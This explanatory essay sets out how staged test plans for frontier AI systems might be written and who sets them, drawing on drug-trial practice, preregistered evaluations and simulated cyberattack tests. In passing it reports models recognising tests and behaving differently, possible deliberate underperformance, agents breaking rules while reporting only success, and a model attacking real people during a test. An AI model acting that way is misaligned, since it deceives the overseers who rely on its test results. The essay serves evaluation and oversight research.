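# Staged test plans for frontier AI systems and who sets them

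## The basic idea of staged testing under an agreed plan

A staged test plan sets out how people will test an AI system, in what order, and what decision each possible result will lead to. The parties agree on the plan before anyone has seen a result. Testing begins in a controlled simulation, where a failure hurts nobody, and continues with studies with people, release to a limited group, and finally monitored trials in real use. The system moves to the next stage only if it achieves the result the plan requires. Medicine has worked in roughly this way for decades. The practice is newer and less consistent for the most capable AI systems, and much of the argument about it concerns who should write the plan and who should make the final decision.

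### Terms

"Frontier AI" has no single definition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses it for particularly capable general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also includes what developers build on such models, such as robots and agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks of several steps with little human help). Neither definition contains a number, though regulators have often wanted one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training as the threshold that had emerged for extra scrutiny. Computing operations are a practical measure because developers know a model's computing budget before training, but often learn what it can do only after training or even after release.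 A computing threshold therefore settles early whom a test plan covers, although it measures a model's size when the concern is about its abilities.

A model is the trained program. A system is the model plus whatever surrounds it, such as a chat window, filters or tools, and the same model can do more with better tools. An evaluation is a systematic assessment of a model's or system's performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities and possible effects, before or after release, and on its own it produces only a finding.

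Three further terms describe how findings lead to decisions. A stage is one step of testing, with its own setting, purpose and level of exposure to the outside world. A gate is the decision whether a system goes on to the next stage. An acceptance criterion is the result the system must reach to pass the gate. The test plan sets out the stages, gates and acceptance criteria.

*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes four phases for software that advises doctors. Developers first validate each component. The software then runs silently in the clinic, with its advice hidden from doctors, while the team checks speed, missing data and safety controls. In the third phase, a study, doctors see the advice but keep their authority over treatment. The last phase is monitoring in ordinary use, with triggers fixed in advance for suspending or retiring the software.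 Success in the silent phase does not by itself justify showing doctors the advice. Each transition between phases, or gate, needs its own acceptance criteria, named people accountable for it, a rollback procedure, and a written record of unresolved risks.

Evaluators set the criteria before they see the results because anyone who sees the score first can choose a pass mark to suit it, often in good faith. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting AI tests, therefore recommends that evaluators publicly register their hypotheses, methods and decision criteria before running any tests.

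### Drug trials as the template

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses medicines, and a new drug goes through a series of steps before it reaches patients. Before any person takes it, researchers must find out through laboratory studies whether it can cause serious harm. According to *Step 2*, a page of the FDA's public guide, these studies are usually small but must give detailed information on dose and toxicity. Trials in people follow. The numbers below come from the FDA's *Step 3*.

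| Step | People exposed | What it protects against | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work | None | Giving people a substance that is plainly toxic | No figure |
| Phase 1 (several months) | 20 to 100 | Doses the body cannot tolerate; acute side effects | About 70% |
| Phase 2 (several months to 2 years) | Up to several hundred | Common short-term risks; a large trial of a drug that shows no promise | About 33% |
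| Phase 3 (1 to 4 years) | 300 to 3,000 | Selling a drug with no real benefit, or with rarer and slower side effects | 25 to 30% |
| Phase 4 (after approval) | Several thousand | Harms that come out only in wide use | Already on sale |

Together, those shares mean that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 pass every stage. The stages screen out most drugs, and a sequence that every product passed would deserve some suspicion.

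Simple arithmetic shows why trials expose more people only as evidence accumulates. A side effect that strikes one person in ten will almost certainly show up among 80 volunteers, and will hurt about eight of them. If researchers had started with 3,000 people, it would have hurt about 300. But small trials are poor at finding rare harms. A side effect that strikes one person in a thousand has only about an 8% chance of appearing among 80 people, and a 95% chance among 3,000. Researchers can therefore find the common harms in a small trial, where fewer people are hurt, and then have grounds for exposing enough people to find the rare ones.

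Each phase also provides information needed for the next. Under the federal regulation, in eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, phase 1 should yield enough knowledge of how the drug behaves in the body for researchers to design a sound phase 2, and phase 3 follows preliminary evidence that the drug works. The phases may overlap, so the sequence is looser than the table suggests. In FDA's *Step 5*, the agency accepts that nobody can have complete information about a drug's safety when the agency approves it, so it keeps collecting reports of problems and can add warnings later.

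In *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us*, Begoli, Bridges and colleagues (2021) applied the template to AI tools that defend computer networks. They proposed four phases: expert review of the design with small tests, a larger test in a controlled environment, a test in conditions that imitate a working network, and monitored deployment with the possibility of recall. The team, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had already run laboratory tests, including one with 100,000 files, but had not yet completed a pilot in real conditions. For that pilot, it planned to use undefended decoy computers as the counterpart of a placebo. The analogy fits these tools fairly well, because each has one job and a buyer can take it off the network.

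### Where the comparison fails

People use the same frontier model to write code, ask about symptoms and run errands on the web. No single trial can cover all of these uses, whereas a drug trial only has to test one substance for a particular condition. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) splits the testing into two stages. Developers first put the base model through standard tests of ability and safety, then test each product built on it in ways that depend entirely on how people will use that product. The product tests end with shadow trials, pilots and staged rollouts. Under this approach, a model passes only for a given use, so a plan has to list the uses it covers.

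AI developers replace whole models within weeks, whereas a company that wants to change a drug's formulation, labelling or dosage strength generally needs the FDA's approval first. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) illustrates the pace. Its protocol, filed on 25 March 2026, committed the team to testing future mid-range chat models from four companies, and the paper appeared in June with results for six of them. If a model went through a four-year phase 3 trial, hardly anyone would still be using it when the results came out. The same experiment suggests a partial remedy, since the team wrote its plan for a class of models that did not yet exist. Such a plan can still apply when a new version is released, but each new version needs at least some of the tests again because the old results do not carry over.

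Some releases are also impossible to undo. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, and anyone can download and copy them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls such releases irreversible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that users can remove the safeguards relatively easily, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that monitoring is harder because copies are difficult to trace once they spread.

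Open-weight models cannot go through the final stage of the template, a trial in real use with a way to stop, once their weights are public, so the developer has to do the equivalent work before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends estimating, before development starts, how much more dangerous the model would be with its safeguards removed, and cites evidence that this difference increases with model size.

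"Exposure" also means something different for AI systems than for drugs. The risk of a drug falls mainly on the person who takes it, so the number of participants puts a rough limit on the harm. An AI system with a dangerous ability could let one user injure thousands of people outside the trial. A pilot with 50 users is therefore small only if the system's permissions are also limited, so planners have to consider what the system can access as well as who can use it.

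### Two things that resemble staged testing

Staged release means giving a system to more and more people over time. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator, which it published in four sizes between February and November because it feared misuse of the full model. Bengio and colleagues list release to limited user groups among the ordinary ways of reducing risk, along with access through controlled online services and licences that forbid certain uses. These measures limit access but don't require testing, and a release schedule can run to its end whatever anyone finds, unless somebody has committed in advance to halt it if there is a particular finding. With such a commitment, staged release becomes one part of staged testing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for this combination for open-weight models. It proposes tiers of release, with every decision tied to concrete,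 testable safety criteria, and no release at all if a model cannot meet them.

A single round of tests before launch measures a system only once, in one setting. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends testing throughout a system's life because performance in controlled environments differs from performance in the world. Later stages give testers more chances to notice that an early result was wrong, though they do not solve these problems.

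### Writing, approving, running and deciding

Someone has to write the test plan, someone approves it, someone runs the tests, and someone decides what follows from the result. One organisation can hold all four roles, or each can go to a different one. US drug law splits them between the developer and the FDA. The developer writes the study protocol, and the FDA has 30 days to review the first application and can order a hold, for instance if volunteers would face unreasonable risk. The developer then arranges the trials, and the FDA decides whether the drug may go on sale. Even with this split, the FDA gives the developer wide latitude in designing the trials and does not require it to take the agency's suggestions.

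In a hypothetical test, an AI model makes 100 attempts to take over a simulated company network. The plan's acceptance criterion is that at least 95 attempts fail. When the test is run, 92 fail, so the model does not meet the criterion.

If the developer holds all four roles, it may withhold the model, add safeguards and test again, or decide that 95 was too strict and release it, and outsiders may never learn which. If a government institute runs the same 100 attempts, the score of 92 comes from people with no product to sell, but the developer still decides what to do about it. If a regulator makes the decision, the same score on the same test means no release until the developer has changed something.

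Belfield's proposal for "release gate regulation" would give government a larger role over time. Companies would start by sharing the results of their own safety tests with the government. Later, independent bodies would also run tests, with access to the model and perhaps to its weights. Eventually, regulators could decide whether to authorise release, and could demand more tests, more safeguards or further training. *Certified Safe* (2024) also argues that approval by a regulator deserves serious consideration. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points to rules that fall in between, including some from the European Commission, under which the company still decides but must explain in a report on the model why it is going ahead.

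### The position in December 2026

Many of the parts exist, but their legal force varies widely. The EU AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, covering areas including evaluations and incident reporting, helps them comply. The Act's testing plans for high-risk systems are separate. California requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents. At the US federal level, as *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* recounts, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for government tests of frontier models, and five developers (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) have voluntary testing arrangements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In February Bengio and colleagues judged that most risk management in the field was still voluntary. The World Internet Conference examined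 public information on 24 countries up to 31 August 2026 and found relatively stable arrangements for mitigating risks, limiting permissions and controlling deployment in only five. None of its 22 indicators measures whether a country requires frontier developers to go through the whole sequence, from simulation to monitored use.

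## What a test plan has to specify

The earlier example of a simulated company network had a pass mark, 95 failed attempts out of 100, but left almost everything else unspecified. The developer could test an older version of the model, or the newest version without the tools that customers will give it. Each attempt could run for ten minutes or ten hours. The developer and a regulator could disagree over whether stealing one password counts as a takeover, and over what to do with attempts that ended when the test computer crashed. Any of these choices could change whether the model passes, so the plan has to specify them too.

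### The exact system

A plan needs to identify the model's version, its scaffold (the software around the model that gives it tools or memory, or divides up its work), the tools themselves, and whether the safeguards are on or off. If the plan doesn't specify the version, testers may not know which model they tested. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, had to discard 2,000 answers because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Testing with safeguards on shows how the product behaves, while testing with them off shows what someone could do after evading the safeguards or stealing the model.

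Gringras's study was designed mainly to measure how much the scaffold matters. Six leading models answered four existing sets of safety questions, on social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered them directly and then inside three simple scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored answers. Gringras preregistered the study, filing the hypotheses and analysis plan with a public archive before collecting the data.

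Two of the scaffolds made little difference. One let the model work in steps with a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, and the other had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. Each lowered the average share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. In the third scaffold, map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, separate calls answer the parts, and a final call combines the answers. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

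Part of that fall probably occurred because most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the scaffold rarely included the options in the calls that answered the parts. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions and five models, four of the models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. The average also combined gains and losses. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer who tested only the bare models would have missed both changes.

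### The claim, the harm and the actor

A test plan needs a claim that testing could show to be false, such as "The agent does not change files outside the folder it has been given." "The agent is safe" is too vague to test, and a developer who leaves the claim that open can run a narrow test and draw a broad conclusion from it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), written for a network of government AI institutes, puts defining objectives before choosing evaluations. Developers often seem to choose the evaluations first. In *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues looked at recent reports from some of the largest developers and found that the developers justified their choice of benchmarks mainly by popularity.

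The plan also has to name the harm and the person or system that might cause it. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators list the ways a system could do harm, design proxy tasks for those harms, try to get the model to perform the tasks, and take some agreed action if it can. Without a named actor, nobody can judge whether the tasks are hard enough or the testers well enough equipped. Two testers working for an afternoon may approximate a curious amateur, but their results show little about what a criminal group could do with six months and its own software. What to measure also depends on the actor. If the concern is a novice, evaluators need to measure uplift, meaning how much better people do with the system than with ordinary tools, and that requires a study with people.

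### Tasks and elicitation

Even the form of a question can change a result. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form and collected 4,400 answers.

| Questions on | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
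| General knowledge (not a safety test) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The percentages are shares of safe or correct answers. On the three safety sets, scores differed by about 5 to 20 points between the multiple-choice and open-ended forms. The ranking also changed, with GPT-5.2 resisting sycophancy best in multiple-choice form and Opus 4.6 in open-ended form. If the plan doesn't specify the form, a developer can pick the one that suits its model. Software checked the multiple-choice answers against a key, while another AI model judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps include any difference between the two scoring methods and don't show that the models became safer when the answer options were removed.

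Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. If the plan doesn't specify that effort, testers can wrongly conclude that a model is weak because they tried too little. According to Barnett and Thiergart, testers who study misuse can compensate for limited elicitation by having more access than the public will get, such as a version without safety training and permission to train it further. They see no such remedy for a model that might cause harm on its own initiative. Testers would have to come close to the limit of its abilities, and nobody yet knows how to show that they have, partly because a model may underperform on purpose.

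### Scoring, pass marks and failed runs

Gringras found that the scoring rule could matter more than anything the models did. An earlier version of the paper used software that searched for typical refusal words, while the current version uses an AI model as judge, as the registered plan required. Gringras compared the two methods on five exploratory findings, and the keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. On one measure, DeepSeek's model appeared to get worse by 14.2 points under the keyword method and better by 3.6 under the judge. The estimated rate of information leaking between model calls was 39.3% under one method and 4.4% under the other. Either method could reasonably be described as "counting refusals", so a plan has to specify the rubric, the judge and how people will check the judge's work.

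If the parties don't set the acceptance criterion before testing, they end up negotiating whether a score of 92 is good enough when they expected 95, usually under pressure from a launch date. Each harm needs its own criterion, because an average can hide a failure. Gringras estimated the reliability of a single score combining the four question sets at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879, and concluded that no one should base a release decision on such a score.

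A test plan also has to specify how to score runs that go wrong, such as when a model returns something the software can't read or reaches its time limit, or when a server fails. Leaving these runs out can overstate the performance of a system that breaks down under strain, while counting them all as failures can penalise a system for faults in the testers' equipment. The choice can reverse a finding. On the multiple-choice questions, the step-by-step scaffold lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 1.6 points when Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 when they were left out. With map-reduce, Opus 4.6's score fell by 14.7 points under the first rule and 10.7 under the second.

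### Reporting and retesting

The plan needs to commit the developer to reporting every planned test, whatever the result. Otherwise, a developer could run ten tests and publish only the best six without misreporting any of them. Carro and colleagues note that developers' reports rarely let a reader know whether the company also ran benchmarks that it left out. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a 2025 reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, covers what the tests measure, how evaluators run them and how the results inform decisions. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department, sets the more general standard that evaluators should share enough information for readers to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, went further by registering its plan before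 the paper was posted and committing to what its abstract would state for each range of possible results.

Last, a test plan has to specify which changes send a system back to testing. Otherwise, a developer can call each new version an update and carry the old result forward for years. Restarting every test after any change would be impractical, since developers adjust their products constantly. A workable plan sorts changes by their likely effect. New weights or wider permissions might require repeating the whole stage, while a new scaffold might require repeating part of it and a new button colour would require no retesting. Gringras's results are a reason to retest after a scaffold change, even when the model stays the same.

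### Why the choices come before the results

Testers who have seen the results can usually find several defensible ways to analyse them. Gringras's plan lists 29 choices open to the analyst. If each had only two options, there would be more than 500 million combinations, and some would give the answer the analyst hoped for. Measuring many outcomes also makes a false alarm more likely. If a drug does nothing and researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. If they name one main outcome beforehand, the risk for that outcome stays at 5%.

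Medicine has some evidence on what happens when researchers must choose their main outcome in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, only 2 (8%) did. All of the later teams had registered their trials before publishing, and none of the earlier teams had. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If those teams had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, about half of the later trials might have reported a success, close to the earlier rate.

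Still, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge, the comparison can't prove that registration caused the drop. All the trials after 2000 in the sample were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so the effect of registering can't be separated from other changes around that time. Ordinary heart care improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an additional benefit. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some explanations, such as a change in the use of placebos, which 60% of trials used before 2000 and 64% used after.

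The fall from 57% to 8% is also a poor guide to how much difference choosing outcomes in advance makes. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry preceded publication, but 12 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before the 1997 law that created the registry. Those teams can't have registered before they started, although they may have registered before they saw the results. A stronger test would compare registered and unregistered trials from the same years, though the reason for choosing outcomes in advance is sound without it.

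Registration also doesn't ensure that researchers follow their plan, as Gringras's own study shows. The questions first registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to be factual questions about AI, so Gringras replaced them through an addendum and kept the originals as a comparison. The final study used a different statistical model from the registered one and added a sixth AI model. A configuration error halved the planned length limit for answers in the scaffolds. The plan called for between 1,000 and 2,000 alternative analyses, but the paper has 18 main and 384 exploratory ones. A registered follow-up was supposed to use new questions, but it reused 600 from the main study and left out the planned statistical tests. Because the plan was registered, readers can see each change and ask whether it helped the conclusion. The fall under map-reduce appeared in all 18 main analyses.

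The study is also limited to fairly mild failings, with no tests of weapons knowledge, hacking or deception. Its scaffolds are simpler than commercial ones, and its models are the versions available in February 2026. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Excluding that model reduces the loss under map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6. The exact figures may not carry over to other systems, but the study gives good reason to set the scaffold, question format and scoring rule before a test begins.

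### Stating the assumptions

A team can follow its plan to the letter and still test the wrong thing. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argue that developers should therefore publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify each one. Three apply to any existing model:

- The evaluators have considered all the relevant ways in which the system could cause harm.
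- A model that fails the proxy task would also fail the real, dangerous task.
- The testers have brought out the model's full ability.

The second assumption, that an attack requires the skill being tested, is easy to overlook. Suppose testers find that a model can't write a new break-in program from scratch. That result isn't reassuring if the model can do the same damage by combining programs that are already public.

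Forecasts about future models need more assumptions. A developer may plan to stop when it sees an early warning, such as a simpler skill that usually comes before a dangerous one. That works only if the simpler skill must come first and the gap between the two is wide enough for testers to notice. Barnett and Thiergart see no current method for predicting the size of that gap, or whether there is one.

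Barnett and Thiergart propose that outside experts review developers' justifications for their assumptions, and that regulators be able to halt development when the justifications are inadequate. They say developers may be able to justify the assumptions about human misuse, but can't yet justify several of those about systems that act on their own. Taken literally, the proposal could therefore stop work on high-risk systems now, even without a bad test result. Someone who finds that too strict can still accept the requirement to list the assumptions, which takes little work and helps reviewers see where the evidence is thin. Barnett and Thiergart think developers should run evaluations even when they can't justify the assumptions, provided nobody uses the results to argue that a system is safe.

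### How often evaluators register a plan

The team behind *Evaluation Cards* drew up a detailed list of what evaluators should settle in advance, based on 730 recommendations from 52 papers. It overlaps with the items above and adds several. Before running a test, evaluators should:

- define what counts as a correct answer, and show that the answer key is sound
- describe the judges, their training and the checks on their work
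- set some test items aside, with rules for revising them
- carry out a pilot and measure a baseline
- check whether the model has seen the items in training, could exploit the scoring, or might recognise that it is under test
- commit themselves to what they will report.

Few public records include any of this. The team's database has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks, though some evaluators may have registered plans without anyone entering the link. The gaps in basic settings are harder to explain. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and score, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Among benchmarks for agents, the fields for the evaluation plan and the limits on each run were always empty. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported a result, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of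 the basic settings on average, and the developers none.

### Surprises

One objection to a fixed plan is that it directs testers to what they already had in mind, while frontier models do things that nobody predicted. A team that must run its 400 agreed tasks may have no time to follow up a strange answer in the twelfth. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a post on a statistics blog, raises a related concern about forecasting research, where committing to one type of model in advance can be needlessly restrictive. It also warns that registration does not guarantee that a study measures what it is supposed to measure.

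The usual reply is that a plan limits how testers describe a finding but leaves them free to look for others. They can add exploratory tests at any time if they label them. Gringras added an experiment on the form of questions after the main results suggested that the missing answer options had caused part of the loss. Gringras froze the design before collecting data and marked the results as exploratory. Carro and colleagues also describe their plan as "not carved in stone". Evaluators can return to an earlier stage if they record what they changed and why.

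Besides labeling exploratory findings, a plan can state in advance that they may delay a release but may not turn a failure at a gate into a pass. A mistaken delay and a mistaken release are not equally harmful. If testers stumble on a serious danger, the finding should be able to delay a release at once, because waiting for a registered test to confirm it would be reckless. An unplanned result that makes a failed system look better deserves more suspicion, because someone had a motive to look for it.

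### A specimen plan

The plan below is for Larch, a hypothetical agent that fixes bugs in a company's software. It covers one gate, between simulation and a trial with 40 programmers. The numbers are illustrative, and a real plan would need a statistical justification for each.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Larch model 3.1 in its standard scaffold, with a file editor, a terminal and no internet access. Safeguards on, as in the planned trial. |
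| Claim | While repairing code, Larch does not read or change anything outside its assigned folder. |
| Harm and actor | Damage to other company systems, or leaked passwords. The cause may be Larch taking a shortcut, or an outsider who hides instructions in a code comment. |
| Tasks | 400 repairs in copies of real projects that contain fake passwords. In 200, a forbidden shortcut would save time. The other 200 contain hidden instructions. An outside tester writes 100 of the 400 and keeps them from the developer. |
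| Elicitation | Three testers spend ten working days on separate practice tasks, looking for instructions that make Larch break the rule. They then freeze the wording. Each run lasts up to two hours. |
| Scoring | Any access outside the folder counts as a violation, even if the repair succeeds. Software reads the activity log. Two people check every flagged run and 40 others, and a third settles disagreements. |
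| Acceptance criteria | At most 2 violations in the shortcut tasks and 4 in the hidden-instruction tasks; no access to a password in any run; at least 240 completed repairs. |
| Failed runs | If the test computer fails before Larch acts, testers repeat the run once. Every other run counts. A run that reaches the time limit is an incomplete repair, and any violation in it still counts. |
| Assumptions | The log captures every action. Larch behaves the same way in copied projects as in live ones. Ten days of effort match what a likely attacker would spend. The developer attaches its evidence for each. |
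| Reporting | All 400 results by type of task, all repeated runs and all departures from the plan, within 30 days and whatever the outcome. Exploratory tests go in a separate section. They may delay the trial but may not reverse a failure. |
| Retesting | New weights, new tools, wider permissions or weaker safeguards restart all 400 tasks. A change to the scaffold's instructions restarts 100. Changes to the display restart none. |
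| Decision | If Larch meets every criterion, the trial may begin. Otherwise the developer changes the system and repeats the stage with new held-back tasks. |

The plan requires 240 completed repairs because an agent that did nothing would never break the rule. Suppose Larch completes 310 repairs and leaves its folder only once in 400 runs, but opens a file of fake passwords when it does. Larch fails under this plan, even though it stayed well below both limits on violations and the developer will be tempted to treat the incident as a fluke.

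## Controlled testing in simulated environments and with people

The specimen plan for Larch starts with copied projects and fake passwords, so that an agent that breaks the rules won't damage anything people need. In a typical staged plan, testers first ask the model questions, then let it act in a simulated workplace or network, and then study people who use it on harmless tasks. Each step usually costs more than the one before and comes closer to real use.

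### Question sets and simulated networks

With a question set, testers give the model a fixed list of questions and compare its answers with a key or scoring guide. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a recent set of 100 routine laboratory tasks in which an agent interprets raw experimental data. The test's purpose determines what counts as failure. A company that wants a laboratory assistant hopes for a high score, but a high score is a warning if the questions measure knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. On the Virology Capabilities Test, leading models score about 52% and human experts about 22%, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026).

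A simulation tests what an agent does over many steps. Testers give it an instruction, some tools, a copy of the environment where it would work, and a limit on time or computing power. They log every command, every file it opens, every connection it attempts and any reasoning it writes down, and they compare the environment before and after. They can't rely on the agent's final report instead, because the agent may break a rule while completing the task and report only that it completed it. In a simulated workplace, the agent usually fails by taking a forbidden action, such as reading a colleague's mail or deleting a backup, whereas in a simulated attack testers worry if it succeeds.

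Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, runs several simulated attacks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes a 32-step attack on a company network that would take human experts about 20 hours. AISI records how many steps a model completes and how much text it processes, so it can distinguish a model that gets stuck at step 28 from one that gets stuck at step 2, although neither takes over the network. The newest version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and an earlier version did so in 3 of 10.

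Simulated tests can become too easy almost at once. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder network, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. AISI called the result a floor on the model's abilities. But the result doesn't show how often such an attack would work against a real company, because the simulated network had no defenders who might notice the intruder and the model's usual safeguards were off. A plan therefore has to specify whether a simulation is meant to measure skill or risk, and a simulation that measures risk needs some defenders. AISI is already building tests with active defences.

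### What each type of assessment can rule out

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes three common types of assessment in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The types differ in what a reassuring result can rule out.

| Type | What testers do | What a reassuring result rules out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | Compare the new model's scores with those of a model they have already assessed | That the new model is more dangerous than the old one, so far as the scores track danger | The new model may have an ability that the tests don't measure, or the earlier assessment may have been wrong |
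| Bottleneck | Test an ability that experts think a harmful plan requires | That the model removes that particular obstacle | Experts may have picked the wrong obstacle, or an attacker may combine two models |
| Threat simulation | Run a large part of the harmful plan from start to finish, with safe substitutes | That the model makes the plan workable under the tested conditions | The study may be too small, or easier or harder than reality |

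A relative assessment can support releasing a new model if it is weaker than one the developer judged safe without safeguards, or if it is about as capable as one that is safe because of particular safeguards and will have those safeguards too. This kind of assessment doesn't help much with a model that outperforms all earlier ones, which is often the kind that worries people most.

Bottleneck assessments assume that an attack requires the skill under test, as Barnett and Thiergart point out. The results also go out of date, because a model that fails with today's tools may pass a few months later when somebody publishes better ones. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests leaving a safety margin or treating the result as valid for a limited time.

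Testers can run a threat simulation without knowing in advance which step is the hardest. But participants in a laboratory study receive equipment, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find, so the study may overstate the danger. A small study may also miss a real effect, so the Forum advises caution about negative results. Because these studies are expensive, it suggests that developers might run them periodically to assess the general level of risk, instead of for every model.

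Developers can work through the three types from least to most expensive and stop when one gives a conclusive result. The Forum notes that in practice they may run several in parallel.

### Checking a simulation against real outcomes

A simulation can look realistic and still be inaccurate. Testers check its accuracy by using it to make a prediction, then comparing that prediction with a small number of real outcomes, much as developers of automated cars repeat simulated manoeuvres on a track.

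In the Larch example, the agent completed 310 of 400 repairs in the copied projects, or about 78%. For its first 20 repairs in live projects, an engineer could approve each change before it takes effect. If the simulation is sound, the agent should complete 15 or 16 of the 20. If it completes only 8, chance can't plausibly explain the gap, and the team has to find out what the copies lack. The plan should state beforehand how large a gap is acceptable.

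Twenty live repairs are enough to check only common behavior. Larch left its folder once in 400 simulated runs, and at that rate the chance of seeing it happen in 20 live repairs is about 5%. The simulation may therefore predict ordinary performance well, but its estimate of rare, serious failures remains unchecked.

One way to check a rare failure is to simulate a real incident and see whether the failure recurs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) did this at AISI after Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a test. In the simulated replications, the model frequently reasoned, as it had in the original incident, that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so.

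Trials with people can also correct the conclusions that experts draw from written tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial with models that had scored well on biology question sets. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. In fact, 6.6% completed them without AI and 5.2% with it. They had underestimated how hard the tasks were and probably overestimated how much the models would help. Developers can use such a result to adjust the score at which a written test should cause concern.

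### When the model suspects a test

Comparisons of this kind are especially important if a model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Testers can no longer assume that good behaviour in a test will carry over to ordinary use, although a model may consider the possibility without believing it, and may behave as usual even if it does.

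A larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because the model would suspect a test in most of the extra runs too. If the 96% figure applied to 400 runs, only 16 would show no sign of that suspicion. A model that broke the rules in 5% of such cases would have a 44% chance of getting through all 16 without a violation. Even those 16 runs would be doubtful, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

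Tests of ability have a related problem, because a model that recognises a test may do worse on it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* raises this as a possible explanation for a dip in Claude Opus 4.6's results. If so, testers who read the dip as a lack of ability would have underestimated the model.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the commentator cheema (2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness from evaluation invariance, the degree to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the resulting change in behaviour. Without that estimate,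 readers know that the results may be biased but can't correct for it. A test plan could require testers to run each task in two versions, one with the usual signs of a test and one as close as possible to ordinary work, and to report the difference in behaviour.

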